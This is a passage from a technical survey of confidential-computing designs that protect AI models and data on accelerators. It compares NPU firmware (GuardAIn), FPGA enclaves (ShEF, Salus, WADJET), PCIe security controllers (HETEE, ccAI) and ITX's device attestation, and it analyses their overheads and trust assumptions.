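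The loading delay comes from decrypting the weights and removing the mappings. The four AI CPU cores together decrypt at most 6.1 GB per second, so the 14 GB of weights in a 7-billion-parameter model take at least 2.3 seconds. Changing the mappings for Llama-2-7B took about seven seconds with ordinary 4-kilobyte pages. With 1-gigabyte pages, it takes about 15 microseconds per page, so this part of the delay almost disappears.

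A provider can ignore a delay of a few seconds if it keeps a model loaded all day, but not if it loads a different model for each customer.

GuardAIn's main new experiments concern training. With protection, training ResNet-152, an image classifier, took 0.0003% longer with batches of 256 images. Training NanoGPT, a language model with 162 million parameters, took 0.16% longer with batches of four. Protection did not change the training loss. Both models are small, and Dhar and colleagues did not train a Llama model because of the cost.

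### How much of PyTorch it can run

Dhar and colleagues criticize ITX for lacking interactive sessions and say that GuardAIn works with an unmodified AI software stack. With GuardAIn, a developer can keep using PyTorch, and a customer can send one prompt after another to a model that is already loaded, which is interactive enough for a chatbot.

The Ascend runtime uses executeModel for graph mode and a different command, compileAndExecute, for eager mode, in which the host issues operations as it goes. GuardAIn's protections start with executeModel, and Dhar and colleagues don't report a test in eager mode. For training, the model owner has to compile the forward pass, the backward pass and the weight update into a single graph in advance.

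This restriction comes from task attestation. The model owner has to compute a tag for the whole sequence before the run starts, which is impossible if the program chooses its next operation based on an earlier result. Supporting eager mode would require trusted software to approve each operation during the run. Graviton uses the runtime in a CPU enclave for this, and Telekine uses the customer's computer.

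Like ITX, GuardAIn therefore runs a program whose owner fixed it beforehand, even though it supports PyTorch. GuardAIn's software is more familiar and has run much larger models, but ITX's compiler also fixes the memory addresses, which GuardAIn leaves to the host. Of the three designs, only GuardNN lets an untrusted host choose each operation during the run, which is possible because one user owns all the secrets.

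Even with a fixed graph, generating text raises a practical problem. A language model produces one token at a time, and software on the host often chooses each token from the model's scores. GuardAIn encrypts the scores for the customer, so the host can't read them, and either the chip or the customer's computer has to choose the token instead. If the customer's computer does it, every token requires a round trip over the network. Dhar and colleagues don't explain which arrangement they intend.

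### Models that need more than one chip

The largest model tested with GuardAIn had 13 billion parameters. It ran out of memory on the 32 GB Ascend 910A when inputs were longer than about 2,000 tokens. A 70-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter takes up 147 GB, so it would need at least five of these chips.

GuardAIn can run separate copies of a small model on several chips. But if one model is split among chips, the chips must constantly exchange encrypted intermediate results. The link between Ascend 910A chips carries 480 gigabits (60 gigabytes) per second, about ten times the AI CPU cores' peak encryption speed. Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that the chips would need dedicated encryption hardware, so the claim that GuardAIn needs no new hardware applies only to models that fit on one chip.

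The Ascend-CC paper also suggests that the design could work on other accelerators with nearby CPU cores, such as NVIDIA's Grace Hopper. But Grace Hopper's CPU is the server's main processor, so using it for decryption would put the host's CPU back in the TCB. The Ascend's AI CPU cores, by contrast, run only firmware that Huawei has signed.

### Later work

No direct successor to GuardAIn appears to have come out in 2026. The closest later work on NPUs, *TZ-LLM* (2025), goes back to trusting the CPU. It uses TrustZone, a protected mode of Arm processors, to protect language models on personal devices. A small trusted driver in TrustZone switches the NPU in and out of a secure mode, while the much larger ordinary driver stays untrusted.

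The ordinary driver still schedules the NPU's work. For each secure job, the trusted driver gives the ordinary driver an empty "shadow job" to queue, then switches the NPU into secure mode to run the real job. Secure and ordinary programs can therefore take turns on the same NPU.

The commercial approach in data centers also relies on a trusted CPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that combines Blackwell GPUs with an Intel TDX confidential virtual machine and encrypts the links between GPUs. The system can therefore protect a model spread over several chips, which GuardAIn cannot yet do.

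## Trusted execution on FPGAs

ITX, GuardNN and GuardAIn rely on the chip's manufacturer to supply the security features. On an FPGA, the user can supply many of them, because the chip has no fixed circuit. A developer describes the circuit, and software tools compile the description into a file called a bitstream, which configures the chip's logic cells and wiring. The same bitstream can contain a neural-network accelerator and the encryption engines that protect it.

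But the cloud provider also loads a circuit. Amazon Web Services (AWS) divides each FPGA into one region for the customer's design and another for its own circuitry, called the shell. The shell connects the customer's design to the PCIe bus and typically loads that design without disturbing the rest of the chip, a technique called partial reconfiguration. *ShEF* (Zhao, Gao and Kozyrakis, 2022) compares the shell to an operating system. The shell protects the board from harmful customer designs, but all of a customer's data passes through it. A hostile provider could use the shell to read or change that data, or to load a different design.

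The shell can also intercept traffic to on-package memory without a physical attack, so ShEF, unlike Graviton, encrypts the data it stores there.

### Why ordinary bitstream encryption is not enough

FPGAs can already load encrypted bitstreams. The owner stores an AES key in the chip, and a built-in circuit uses it to decrypt the bitstream. Manufacturers designed this for a single owner who can install the key at a secure site before deploying the chip. In the cloud, however, many customers use the same chip one after another, and they never have physical access to it.

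An AES key is also poorly suited to remote attestation. The same key encrypts and decrypts, so anyone who can check a report made with it could also forge one. ShEF solves this by adding a signing key to the FPGA. SGX-FPGA and Salus use a CPU enclave to check the FPGA.

### ShEF: trusting the FPGA alone

ShEF doesn't trust the host's CPU, its software or the shell. The data owner has to trust the FPGA's manufacturer and the developer of the accelerator. A protected job starts as follows:

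1. At the factory, the manufacturer stores an AES key in the FPGA. It also puts a private signing key in the FPGA's firmware and encrypts the firmware with the AES key.
2. When the board starts, code in read-only memory decrypts the firmware. The firmware measures a small program called the Security Kernel and creates an attestation key tied to the device and to that measurement. It then starts the Security Kernel on a separate processor within the FPGA.
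3. The provider uses the Security Kernel to load its shell.
4. The data owner contacts the developer's server, which sends the Security Kernel a random number. The Security Kernel replies with a signed report that includes this number and a hash of the encrypted bitstream.
5. The developer's server checks the report and the device's certificate. It also looks up the Security Kernel's hash in a public list. If everything matches, it sends the bitstream key over an encrypted channel.
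6. The Security Kernel decrypts the bitstream in on-chip memory and loads the accelerator next to the shell.
7. The data owner chooses a data key and encrypts it with a public key from the developer. The matching private key is inside the bitstream, so an impostor design can't recover the data key.

The Security Kernel keeps running during the job and monitors the chip's programming and debugging ports.

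#### What the Shield protects

The developer places a circuit called the Shield between the accelerator and the shell. The Shield encrypts and authenticates the commands and data that pass between them, including everything the accelerator stores outside the FPGA's logic.

The developer can divide memory into regions and choose different protection for each. The Shield splits a region into chunks and gives each chunk a 16-byte authentication tag. The tag also covers the chunk's address, so the shell can't swap two chunks unnoticed.

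The shell could still return an old version of a chunk with its old tag, so for regions that the accelerator rewrites, the Shield keeps an on-chip counter for each chunk and includes the counter in the tag. Data that the accelerator only reads, such as a network's weights, doesn't need counters.

For LeNet, a small neural network, Zhao and colleagues used 4,096-byte chunks for the weights and 64-byte chunks for the intermediate results. The intermediate results took up about 1 MB, or 16,384 chunks, and their counters took up 16 KB. Each counter is therefore one byte and returns to its starting value after 256 writes. A long-running service would need larger counters or regular key changes.

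#### The cost depends on memory use

Zhao and colleagues measured the Shield on AWS's F1 service, using different key lengths and encryption speeds:

| Workload | Use of memory | Running time compared with no protection |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining | Registers only | Almost the same |
| One convolutional layer | Long reads and writes, in batches | 1.20 to 1.35 times |
| Geometric transformation of images | Scattered reads | 1.41 to 2.22 times |
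| Digit recognition | Long reads and writes, without batches | 1.85 to 3.15 times |
| LeNet | Long reads of weights, scattered access to intermediate results | 3.20 to 3.83 times |

LeNet spent much of its time waiting for the Shield to authenticate large chunks of weights. Authenticating parts of each chunk in parallel reduced its running time to 2.31 times the unprotected time. This overhead of 131% is slightly above the 0–122% range that Zhao and colleagues give in their introduction.

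Tuning helped even more in a secure storage system, where it cut the overhead from 298% to 20%. To benefit from ShEF's flexibility, however, the developer has to understand the accelerator's memory traffic.

No test covered the whole system in a cloud. Zhao and colleagues ran the full start-up process on a small local board, where it took 5.1 seconds. AWS didn't allow them to install that process on F1, so they measured the Shield there assuming that start-up and attestation had worked.

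### SGX-FPGA: pairing an enclave with a known board

*SGX-FPGA* (Xia, Luo and colleagues, 2021) runs the user's application in an SGX enclave. A second enclave, the CPU controller, encrypts data on its way to the FPGA, where a circuit called the secure monitor decrypts it and passes it to the accelerator.

The FPGA proves its identity with a physically unclonable function, a circuit whose responses depend on tiny manufacturing differences. The CPU controller stores a list of challenges and the board's correct responses. The FPGA and the controller also use the function to establish encryption keys.

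Setting up a connection for a remote user took 1.64 seconds, compared with 0.38 seconds for SGX alone. After that, the overhead grew by about 0.06 milliseconds per kilobyte of data. With the largest inputs tested, a neural network took 183 milliseconds instead of 158, and K-means, a method of grouping data, took 38 instead of 16. The overhead for the neural network was 16% to 26%, depending on input size, though Xia and colleagues call it negligible.

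They also describe SGX-FPGA as immediately deployable. Zou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Salus*, object that someone has to record each board's responses before a customer can use it. A cloud developer normally doesn't know which board a customer will get. SGX-FPGA also sends the user its attestation report before checking the FPGA, so the report alone doesn't show that sending data is safe.

*DF-TEE*, by Xia and Wei, two of SGX-FPGA's designers, extends the approach to pools of FPGAs. A trusted server compiles the user's program into bitstreams.

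### Salus: putting a secret into the bitstream

Salus (a different system from Salus-GPU, which encrypts GPU memory) avoids the list of responses by giving the FPGA a new secret each time the FPGA loads a design. It uses two enclaves on the host, one for the user's application and one called the secure manager. The developer includes a small checking circuit in the accelerator's bitstream, with an empty space for the secret.

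1. The data owner sends the application enclave the expected hash of the bitstream and the location of the empty space. The application enclave checks the secure manager and passes both on.
2. The secure manager asks the FPGA's manufacturer for the AES key stored in that particular chip. The manufacturer attests the secure manager before sending the key.
3. The secure manager checks the bitstream's hash, writes a random secret into the empty space and encrypts the bitstream with the chip's key.
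4. The shell loads the encrypted bitstream, and the FPGA's built-in circuit decrypts it.
5. The secure manager sends the checking circuit a random number with a MAC computed from the secret. The circuit verifies the MAC and returns another.
6. If the answer is correct, the application enclave sends the data owner one report that covers both enclaves and the FPGA.

A correct answer shows that the whole design is genuine. Partial reconfiguration overwrites every logic cell in the customer's region, so an attacker can't keep the checking circuit and replace only the accelerator.

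This works only if the shell can't read the secret back from the chip. Existing FPGAs let the shell read their configuration memory. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that the manufacturer would have to release a new loading circuit to prevent this. The provider builds the shell, so users would also need evidence that it contains the new circuit. Zou and colleagues suggest restricting providers to certain versions of the design software, but leave the details to future work.

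Zhao and colleagues argue that ShEF has the same weakness, but they don't explain whether its Security Kernel, which monitors the programming ports, would stop the shell from reading the configuration memory.

#### Fast accelerators, partly protected

Starting and checking a design took 18.8 seconds on a server with an FPGA card. Inserting the secret took almost three-quarters of this time, because Zou and colleagues ran a general-purpose bitstream editor inside the enclave. A specialized tool could probably be much faster.

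Protection slowed three accelerators by no more than 5%, although two of the unprotected times came from another team's published measurements. The five accelerators tested ran 1.17 to 15.64 times as fast as the same programs in an SGX enclave.

These results don't show that Salus is more efficient than ShEF. Salus leaves memory protection to the developer, and its machine-learning tests encrypted only the input, not the weights or outputs. The added memory circuits encrypted data but didn't authenticate it, whereas ShEF's Shield does both.

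### One private accelerator under both approaches

Suppose a company has designed a neural-network accelerator, and a hospital rents a cloud FPGA to run it on medical scans. The hospital wants to hide the scans from the cloud provider, and the company wants to hide its circuit.

| Question | ShEF | Salus |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the bitstream key? | The company, which releases it to the Security Kernel | The manufacturer, which releases the chip's key to the secure manager |
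| What if the provider loads another design? | It lacks the private key needed to recover the hospital's data key | It lacks the random secret and fails the check |
| Who could still swap the design? | The company or the manufacturer, or an attacker who breaks the Security Kernel | The manufacturer, an attacker who breaks the enclave, or the shell if it can read the secret |
| What must the hospital verify? | That it is talking to the company's real server, which checks the FPGA | The enclaves' report, and that it has the right bitstream hash |

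With ShEF, the hospital has to trust the company completely. The company knows the private key inside the bitstream, so it could work with the cloud provider to recover the hospital's data key and read the scans. The company also has to keep a server running to approve each new session.

With Salus, the hospital can start a job without the company taking part. But the chip's AES key stays the same from one customer to the next, so an attacker who broke the enclave and stole the key from the secure manager once could decrypt later customers' bitstreams for that chip and find their secrets.

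Salus also does less to hide the company's circuit. It encrypts the bitstream for loading, but Zou and colleagues describe only an integrity check for the file that the secure manager receives, so the company would need a separate way to deliver that file confidentially.

ShEF keeps the private key in encrypted firmware and allows the Security Kernel to run on a processor built from the FPGA's own logic, although the prototype used an Arm core. Zou and colleagues therefore overstate the difference between ShEF and their own design when they criticize ShEF for needing an extra Arm processor with a built-in private key. Both designs need the manufacturer to install and manage keys.

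### WADJET: approving a whole job

Some chips combine CPU cores and FPGA logic. Software on the CPU cores controls the accelerator by writing to its registers. *WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) describes a system built for such a chip, in which one matrix multiplication takes 12 register writes. These set the addresses and sizes of the matrices, and the last one starts the job.

Checking each write separately isn't enough, because hostile software could assemble an unapproved job from genuine writes by combining the first half of one approved job with the second half of another. El-Hadedy tested 11,000 such mixtures in a software model. With separate checks, 8,000 of them started an unapproved job.

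WADJET therefore checks the whole job before it releases any part of it. A separate board, called the authority, encrypts and authenticates all 12 writes together with a sequence number. A circuit in the FPGA logic, called the gate, decrypts the job. If the job is genuine and its number is higher than any the gate has accepted, the gate records the number and performs the writes itself. The CPU has no other path to the accelerator's registers.

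El-Hadedy ran a 30-layer language model on this system, and each pass required 210 jobs. The gate released all 21,000 approved jobs. It rejected all 12,600 altered jobs and all 2,100 repeated ones, and accepted a new approved job after each rejection. A formal proof covers every possible input to the gate's release logic, assuming the encryption circuit works correctly.

Submitting a job took about 13 microseconds instead of 3, which added roughly 0.5% to 1.4% to the accelerator's running time. These figures don't include the time the authority needs to prepare and send the job.

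WADJET protects neither the model nor its data, so it complements a design like ShEF. It still requires some trust in the CPU. Trusted start-up software has to load the gate's key, and untrusted software must not be able to reset or reconfigure the FPGA logic. On the chip El-Hadedy used, CPU software can reset and reconfigure that logic. A product would have to restrict these controls to TrustZone, which the prototype doesn't do.

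*T-Edge* (2024) gives TrustZone a larger role on the same kind of chip. A security controller in TrustZone oversees the FPGA's reconfiguration and its communication with the CPU cores. WADJET needs less trusted software than T-Edge while jobs run, but it also needs a separate authority.

### What cloud services allow

AWS keeps control of the bitstream. Its *Amazon FPGA Images (AFIs) Guide* describes how customers of the current F2 service submit a partly compiled design, which AWS turns into an encrypted and signed image. Customers then load the image by its identification number. On the older F1 service, Amazon gives nobody access to the bitstreams, not even the customers who designed them, according to an answer on AWS's support forum, *AWS AFI generated by F1 instance*.

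Customers can still add encryption circuits to their designs, but they can't use ShEF or Salus to protect themselves from AWS unless AWS changes its service. ShEF requires the developer to put a private key in the bitstream and keep it secret from the provider, but AWS compiles the bitstream itself. Salus requires an enclave to change and encrypt the bitstream just before loading.

Azure's FPGA attestation service checks a customer's design and produces the bitstream, according to Microsoft's *FPGA attestation for Azure NP-Series VMs (Preview)*. It therefore helps protect Azure from the customer, but doesn't prove to the customer what the FPGA is running. Microsoft also requires customers to use its own shell, and plans to retire the NP-series VMs on May 31, 2027.

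## Placing a separate security controller between host and accelerator

Graviton and ITX need new circuits in the accelerator, and GuardAIn needs new firmware from the manufacturer. A cloud provider that already owns older GPUs can't add either itself. A third approach leaves the CPU and the accelerator unchanged and puts a trusted device, called a security controller, on the path between them.

One type of security controller can protect GPUs and NPUs from several manufacturers because nearly all server accelerators exchange data and commands with the host in PCIe packets. These packets have a standard format, even though the accelerators differ greatly inside. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *ccAI* that most clouds still rely on accelerators with no confidential mode, and that the hardware for TDISP will take years to mature. A controller could protect the chips these clouds already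 have.

The extra hardware need not cost much. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving, Compute- and Data-Intensive Computing using Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environment* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2019) puts the cost of a controller, switch chips and circuit boards for eight GPUs at $2,779. At the prices used in the paper, that is about 4% of the cost of eight Tesla V100 GPUs, or 17% of the cost of eight much cheaper Tesla P4s.

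### HETEE: a sealed box of accelerators

That estimate was for an early version of HETEE (Heterogeneous TEE), whose controller ran the GPU driver and the AI software. *Enabling Rack-scale Confidential Computing using Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environment* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2020) describes a later version that moves this software to small servers next to the controller, leaving much less code on the controller.

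The 2020 design puts all the accelerators of a server rack in one box with the controller, the small servers and a PCIe switch. According to *T-Edge*, the box has a tamper-resistant chassis that detects and responds to intrusion.

The switch determines which computer can see which accelerator, and only the controller can configure it. Normally, a GPU in the box appears as a device of an ordinary server in the rack. For a confidential job, the controller connects the GPU to one of the small servers instead, and the GPU disappears from the ordinary server's address space. A job runs roughly as follows:

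1. The controller sends the user an attestation report on its own software, and the two agree on a key.
2. The user requests a number and type of accelerators. The controller assigns them to a small server and verifies that server as it starts.
3. The user encrypts the program and data and sends them through the untrusted host, which places them in a queue.
4. Hardware inside the box decrypts them, and the small server runs the program with an ordinary GPU driver.
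5. The controller encrypts the results and returns them through the host.
6. The controller restores the small server and the accelerators to a clean state.

#### Clearing a GPU between jobs

The last step is harder than it sounds, because manufacturers design their quick resets for speed and these can leave data behind. In 2019, Zhu and colleagues compared several methods on an NVIDIA Titan X:

| Method | Time | What it clears |
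|---|---|---|
| Reset command in CUDA | 71 milliseconds | Resources of the current process |
| NVIDIA's reset tool | 975 milliseconds | The main kinds of GPU memory; its effect on the rest is unknown |
| Purpose-built programs | About 94 milliseconds in total | Registers, memory and caches |
| Switching the power off and on | Minutes | Everything |

One suggestion is to combine the purpose-built programs with CUDA's own commands. This is fast enough for a shared pool of GPUs, but it can't clear buffers that software can't reach. A customer who wants to be sure nothing remains has to wait for a power cycle.

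#### Speed, and the CPU in the box

The 2019 prototype used an FPGA board as the controller and four Tesla M40 GPUs. The board's Arm processor couldn't run CUDA, so the GPU driver ran on the host instead. The prototype therefore provided an estimate of HETEE's speed but not a test of its security. On average, it reduced throughput by 12.34% for inference and 9.87% for training, and it more than doubled the time for a single inference task.

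As with HIX, the slowdown depended on data movement, so small networks slowed the most. With AlexNet in batches of 16, four GPUs under HETEE were no faster than one, and ran at about 40% of the speed of four unprotected GPUs. Zhu and colleagues report much smaller performance losses for the 2020 version, at most 2.17% for inference and 0.95% for training. But these figures are for ResNet-152, a large network that was also one of the better cases in 2019.

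HETEE doesn't need a TEE on the host's CPU because it uses the CPU of a small server inside its box instead. That server's processor, operating system and driver are all part of the TCB. The controller checks that the server starts from a signed copy of its operating system, but that copy can still contain bugs. The user benefits because the provider's own software never runs on the server's CPU and the controller reloads the operating system before the next job.

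### A controller for a whole data center

Dhar, who also led the work on Ascend-CC, wanted a design that could span many racks and include newer accelerators with their own TEEs. Dhar, Sridhara and colleagues (2022), in *Empowering Data Centers for Next Generation Trusted Computing*, compared five arrangements and explained why watching the bus is not enough:

- The provider can change an accelerator's settings or firmware, and bus traffic doesn't reveal the accelerator's internal state.
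- The controller can't see what a program does inside the chip. If two customers shared an old accelerator, one customer's program might read the other's data.
- Someone with physical access could bypass the controller by connecting two accelerators directly.

In this design, each accelerator without its own TEE serves one customer at a time, is reset between customers, and is locked in a tamper-detecting container with the controller. Accelerators that have their own TEEs stay outside the container and communicate directly with the customer's other TEEs.

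Dhar, Sridhara and colleagues published the revised design in 2024 in *Confidential Computing with Heterogeneous Devices at Cloud-Scale*. The controller has an encrypted side facing the data center and an unencrypted side facing the accelerators. A routing table lists each job's devices and key.

Suppose a job uses two NPUs in the container and a confidential virtual machine elsewhere. The virtual machine encrypts its data with the job's key, and the controller checks and decrypts the data before passing it to the first NPU. If the first NPU sends an intermediate result to the second, the controller only checks that both belong to the same job. If the second NPU were in another rack, the first NPU's controller would encrypt the result and the second NPU's controller would decrypt it.

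This encryption runs from the virtual machine to the controller. Dhar and colleagues assume that the attacker also controls the server's chipset and start-up firmware, so they don't rely on PCIe link encryption.

#### Low overheads from a partly simulated system

The researchers produced a detailed chip layout for the part of the controller that handles data, but didn't manufacture it. They recorded traffic from an AMD confidential virtual machine and replayed it through this design in three tests:

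| Test | Device behind the controller | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and writing files | Simulated solid-state drive | 1.84% to 1.94% |
| Database queries | Ordinary x86 server | 3.6% to 4.37% |
| Image recognition with two ResNets | Huawei Ascend 310 NPU | Up to 5.3% |

The second test conflicts with the argument for the design. Dhar and colleagues criticize HETEE for requiring trust in the operating system of its small servers, and say their design avoids this by allowing no ordinary CPU behind the controller. But the database server in the second test had an ordinary CPU and sat behind the controller, and its user would have to trust its operating system.

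They also write that one controller chip can serve up to 2,236 NPUs. This number comes from dividing the controller's bandwidth by the bandwidth an NPU needs to run RetinaNet, which takes a long time to process each image. The same calculation for ResNet-34 gives 53 to 90 NPUs. The prototype's routing table has only 1,024 entries, and the number of PCIe connections would limit the total further.

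### ccAI: sorting PCIe packets

ccAI is designed for ordinary servers and existing software. The application, driver and runtime run unmodified in a confidential virtual machine, together with a small added module called the Adaptor. The controller sits between the server's PCIe port and the accelerator.

A PCIe packet's header shows its type, sender, receiver and address. The controller first discards packets from anyone other than the authorized virtual machine. It then uses a second table to decide how to treat the rest:

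| Traffic | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Users' data, model weights and results | Encryption and an integrity check |
| Ordinary commands, register values and generic model code | An integrity check, plus checks on important values such as the location of the page tables |
| Interrupts and harmless status requests | None |

The user can change these rules through the Adaptor, which sends them to the controller in encrypted form.

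Suppose a customer sends a prompt to a language model on an NVIDIA A100, a GPU with no confidential mode:

1. The driver prepares to copy the prompt to the GPU as usual.
2. The Adaptor finds the prompt in memory, encrypts it and places the result in a bounce buffer.
3. The GPU requests the data by DMA. The controller intercepts the packets, checks them and decrypts their contents.
4. The GPU receives the plain prompt, just as it would from an ordinary server. The answer returns the same way in reverse.

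When the job ends, the controller restarts the GPU to clear its memory, caches and registers.

Encrypting only the sensitive packets saves work, but someone watching the bus can still read many of the commands. ccAI's threat model excludes side channels, so the system doesn't hide what the commands and their timing reveal about a model.

#### Five accelerators, one controller

Wang and colleagues built the controller on an FPGA and tested it with five accelerators: NVIDIA's A100, T4 and an RTX 4090-series card, Tenstorrent's N150d NPU and Enflame's S60 GPU. Responses took 0.34% to 2.40% longer, although the T4 and N150d ran a smaller language model because they have less memory. The tests are good evidence of compatibility and cover a much wider range of hardware than those for most accelerator TEEs, which work with only one type of chip.

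More detailed tests used Llama-2-7B on the A100. Single requests took less than 1% longer at every prompt length, while batches of 24 or more took about 5% longer. These results fall within the headline range of 0.05% to 5.67%, but the wait for the first token grew by as much as 6.13%.

The low overhead depends on sending fewer messages between the Adaptor and the controller. In an early version, the Adaptor asked the controller for the address and size of each transfer separately. The controller now sends these details in batches, and the Adaptor announces a large transfer once instead of piece by piece. These changes, together with faster encryption in the virtual machine, made responses roughly eight to ten times as fast.

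Wang and colleagues contrast their results with delays of more than 20% on the H100. Other teams measured the H100 delays, so the comparison doesn't show that ccAI is faster.

### Why a bus controller still needs a CPU

Both ccAI and the data-center design require a CPU TEE. Dhar and colleagues require every job to include at least one CPU TEE to run software such as PyTorch.

The dependence arises because the controller can tell whether a command came from the right sender but can't work out which command the model needs next. The application and driver do that, and an older accelerator can't run them itself. If they ran in the untrusted operating system, the host could read the data before it was encrypted, even though the controller protected the bus.

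A bus controller therefore supplies security features that the accelerator lacks, but it does not determine where the application and driver should run. With ccAI, as with NVIDIA's confidential GPUs, a flaw in the CPU TEE could expose a customer's data. HETEE avoids that risk, but it needs extra servers, and developers must adapt their applications to its task interface.

#### The same idea inside a chip

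*TeeM3* (Asmussen, Haas and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea within a single chip. Each processor core, accelerator or block of memory has its own tile, and a small hardware unit controls all communication between that tile and the others. These units can reserve memory for particular tiles and lock the connections between them. The operating system can then stop a protected program and reclaim its tile, but can't read its data.

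In TeeM3, as in ccAI, an accelerator can have its own TEE without any built-in security features. Users also don't need to trust the cores outside the protected tiles, apart from the one that handles attestation. TeeM3 shows that hardware outside an accelerator can isolate the accelerator from an untrusted operating system. However, it requires a new chip, so it can't protect the GPUs already in data centers, and Asmussen and colleagues designed it for devices such as industrial robots and cars.

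### Trusting what is inside the box

An older accelerator can't decrypt its input, so data travels unencrypted from the controller to the accelerator. A probe on that connection could read everything the controller had decrypted.

The designers of all three systems respond by sealing the hardware. ccAI's chassis has pressure and temperature sensors, and the controller includes their status in its attestation report. In the data-center design, a separate microcontroller monitors the hardware for tampering and triggers a reset that erases the data. In 2019, Zhu and colleagues even considered circuits that would destroy themselves if someone opened the box.

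Sealing the chassis is a reasonable answer in principle, and it also protects memory chips on the accelerator's circuit board. But the security of the whole system then depends on the chassis, and neither Dhar's team nor the ccAI team reports trying to break into one. Accelerators also fail, so someone has to be able to open the chassis to replace them, and customers need a way to know that this person didn't add a probe.

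The accelerator's firmware is a harder problem. HETEE's 2019 version measures only the controller's software, on the grounds that the controller cleans the accelerators between jobs. Dhar and colleagues switch each accelerator off and on to restore its factory configuration. This removes leftover data, but if an attacker has replaced the firmware in the accelerator's permanent storage, the accelerator could load the altered version again.

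ccAI's threat model assumes that the accelerator's firmware contains no malicious code. Wang and colleagues point out that current accelerators check their firmware's signature, and that the controller can request evidence from any accelerator with its own root of trust. For other accelerators, they suggest software-based checks or a direct connection for inspecting the device. These suggestions are least developed for the older chips that most need them.

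The controller limits the damage that bad firmware can do. The firmware can't send data directly to an attacker, because the controller blocks unauthorized destinations and encrypts results for the customer. But the firmware could still falsify the results, or hide secrets in permanent storage until the accelerator returns to ordinary use. The second risk matters particularly for HETEE, which switches the same GPUs between confidential and ordinary jobs.

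Finally, customers have to trust the controller's manufacturer as well as the accelerator's, even though ccAI's controller has its own root of trust and measured boot, which reveal later changes to its firmware. They also have to trust whoever put the two together and sealed the chassis. If the cloud provider did that work, it could have installed a probe before the sensors were switched on.

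## How an accelerator proves what it is and what it runs

A bus controller can prove its own identity but has only indirect evidence about an older accelerator behind it. An accelerator with its own root of trust can sign a report that a remote user can check. Accelerator-only designs depend on these reports because their users trust nothing on the host.

ITX is the best-documented example. Vaswani and colleagues implemented the start-up process and report signing on their development board, but the certificates and factory procedures they describe were plans for a product.

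### From a random secret to a signed report

ITX's security chip, the CCU, is a standard microcontroller with a region of write-once memory. Its firmware has three layers. The primary bootloader, which nobody can change after manufacture, starts first and loads the secondary bootloader. The secondary bootloader creates the keys and then starts the confidential compute engine (CCE), which manages the TEEs.

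The first time the CCU starts, the primary bootloader generates a random number called the unique device secret and stores it in memory that the other firmware layers can't read. The secret never leaves the CCU, so even Graphcore doesn't know it, whereas *TEE Anchor* (2026) says that CPU makers know either the attestation key or the secret it is derived from. Someone who stole Graphcore's records therefore couldn't copy a card's key from them, but Graphcore could still certify a fake device.

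At every later start, the CCU follows a variant of the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), an industry scheme for combining a device secret with hashes of the firmware:

1. The primary bootloader checks Graphcore's signature on the secondary bootloader and hashes its code.
2. It derives one value from the device secret alone and another from the secret and the hash. It passes both values on and erases its working copies of the secret.
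3. The secondary bootloader uses the two values to derive three key pairs.
4. It signs a certificate for the attestation key that includes a hash of the CCE. It then erases the other secrets and gives the CCE only the attestation key.

| Key | What it depends on | Who certifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Card identity key | Device secret | Graphcore |
| Platform identity key | Device secret and secondary bootloader | Graphcore and the card identity key |
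| Attestation key | Device secret, secondary bootloader and CCE | Platform identity key |

If an attacker installs a different CCE, the CCU derives a different attestation key, so the altered firmware can't sign reports with the genuine version's key.

The CCE signs a report on each job. Before releasing any data, a user checks the certificates, including whether Graphcore has revoked any. The user also compares the firmware hashes with Graphcore's list of approved versions and reviews the job manifest.

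The report also contains the public key share that the CCU generated for this run, and the user encrypts the data keys with a secret based on that share. This ties the report to the session. A host could replay an old report, but it could not decrypt the data keys as long as the CCU has discarded the private half of the old share.

#### Attacks in the factory and on the board

Vaswani and colleagues assume that an attacker may control the factory and so could fit a CCU with a malicious bootloader. In their plan, Graphcore puts a secret into the encrypted bootloader for each batch of CCUs. Once a CCU is on a board, Graphcore sends it a random number and certifies the card only if the reply is signed with a key derived from the batch secret.

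The prototype has a weakness that certificates can't fix. A control microcontroller connects the CCU and the IPU, which are separate chips. Someone who tampers with the wiring could falsify the measurement of the microcontroller's firmware on its way to the CCU. The report is therefore better evidence about the CCU than about the rest of the board. Vaswani and colleagues propose moving the root of trust onto the IPU itself.

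### What happens when the firmware changes

Updating the CCE is simple. The CCU derives a new attestation key at the next start, and the platform identity key certifies it.

Updating the secondary bootloader is harder because it changes the platform identity key, so Graphcore's certificate for the old key no longer applies. Graphcore can't calculate the new key because it doesn't know the device secret. Collecting new keys from cards in distant data centers would be slow, and Graphcore would have to check that each request came from a real card.

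ITX instead uses the card identity key, which stays the same. The card signs a certificate for its new platform identity key, and this certificate includes the hash of the new bootloader. Graphcore separately publishes a certificate that approves the hash. A user who has both certificates can verify the updated card.

#### Impersonating another version

This solution is flawed because the secondary bootloader can use the private card identity key. Suppose version 1 of the bootloader has a serious bug, and Graphcore has replaced it with version 2. An attacker can reinstall version 1, use the bug to take control of it, and then use the key.

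1. The attacker creates a new key pair.
2. Using the card identity key, the attacker signs a certificate stating that this pair is the platform identity key of version 2.
3. The attacker uses the pair to certify a false attestation key, and can then sign any report.

Every signature is valid, and the user sees a card with up-to-date firmware. This is a chosen-firmware attack.

The CCU's signature check is a strong defense against firmware the attacker wrote. But version 1 has a genuine signature, so the CCU would also have to refuse downgrades. The card identity key never changes, so an attacker who copied it could keep forging reports after the card returned to version 2, until Graphcore revoked the card's identity.

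The proposed fix creates the card and platform identity keys in the primary bootloader. The primary bootloader signs a statement containing the new platform identity key and the true hash of the secondary bootloader, then erases the private card identity key before the secondary bootloader starts. A compromised version 1 of the secondary bootloader could still sign with its own platform identity key, but the hash in the statement would identify it as version 1.

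The fix adds code to the layer that nobody can update, so a bug in that code would be permanent. Vaswani and colleagues left the fix out of the prototype to keep that layer simple. It still seems worthwhile for a product, because it limits the damage from bugs in the secondary bootloader, which contains more complex cryptographic code.

### Other roots of trust

| Design | Source of the device's identity | Who checks it |
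|---|---|---|
| Graviton | Secret fused into the GPU | Runtime in a CPU enclave |
| NVIDIA H100 | Key fused into the GPU | Software in a confidential virtual machine |
| ITX | Random secret generated in the CCU | Each user directly |
| Ascend-CC and GuardAIn | Hardware security module | Each user directly |
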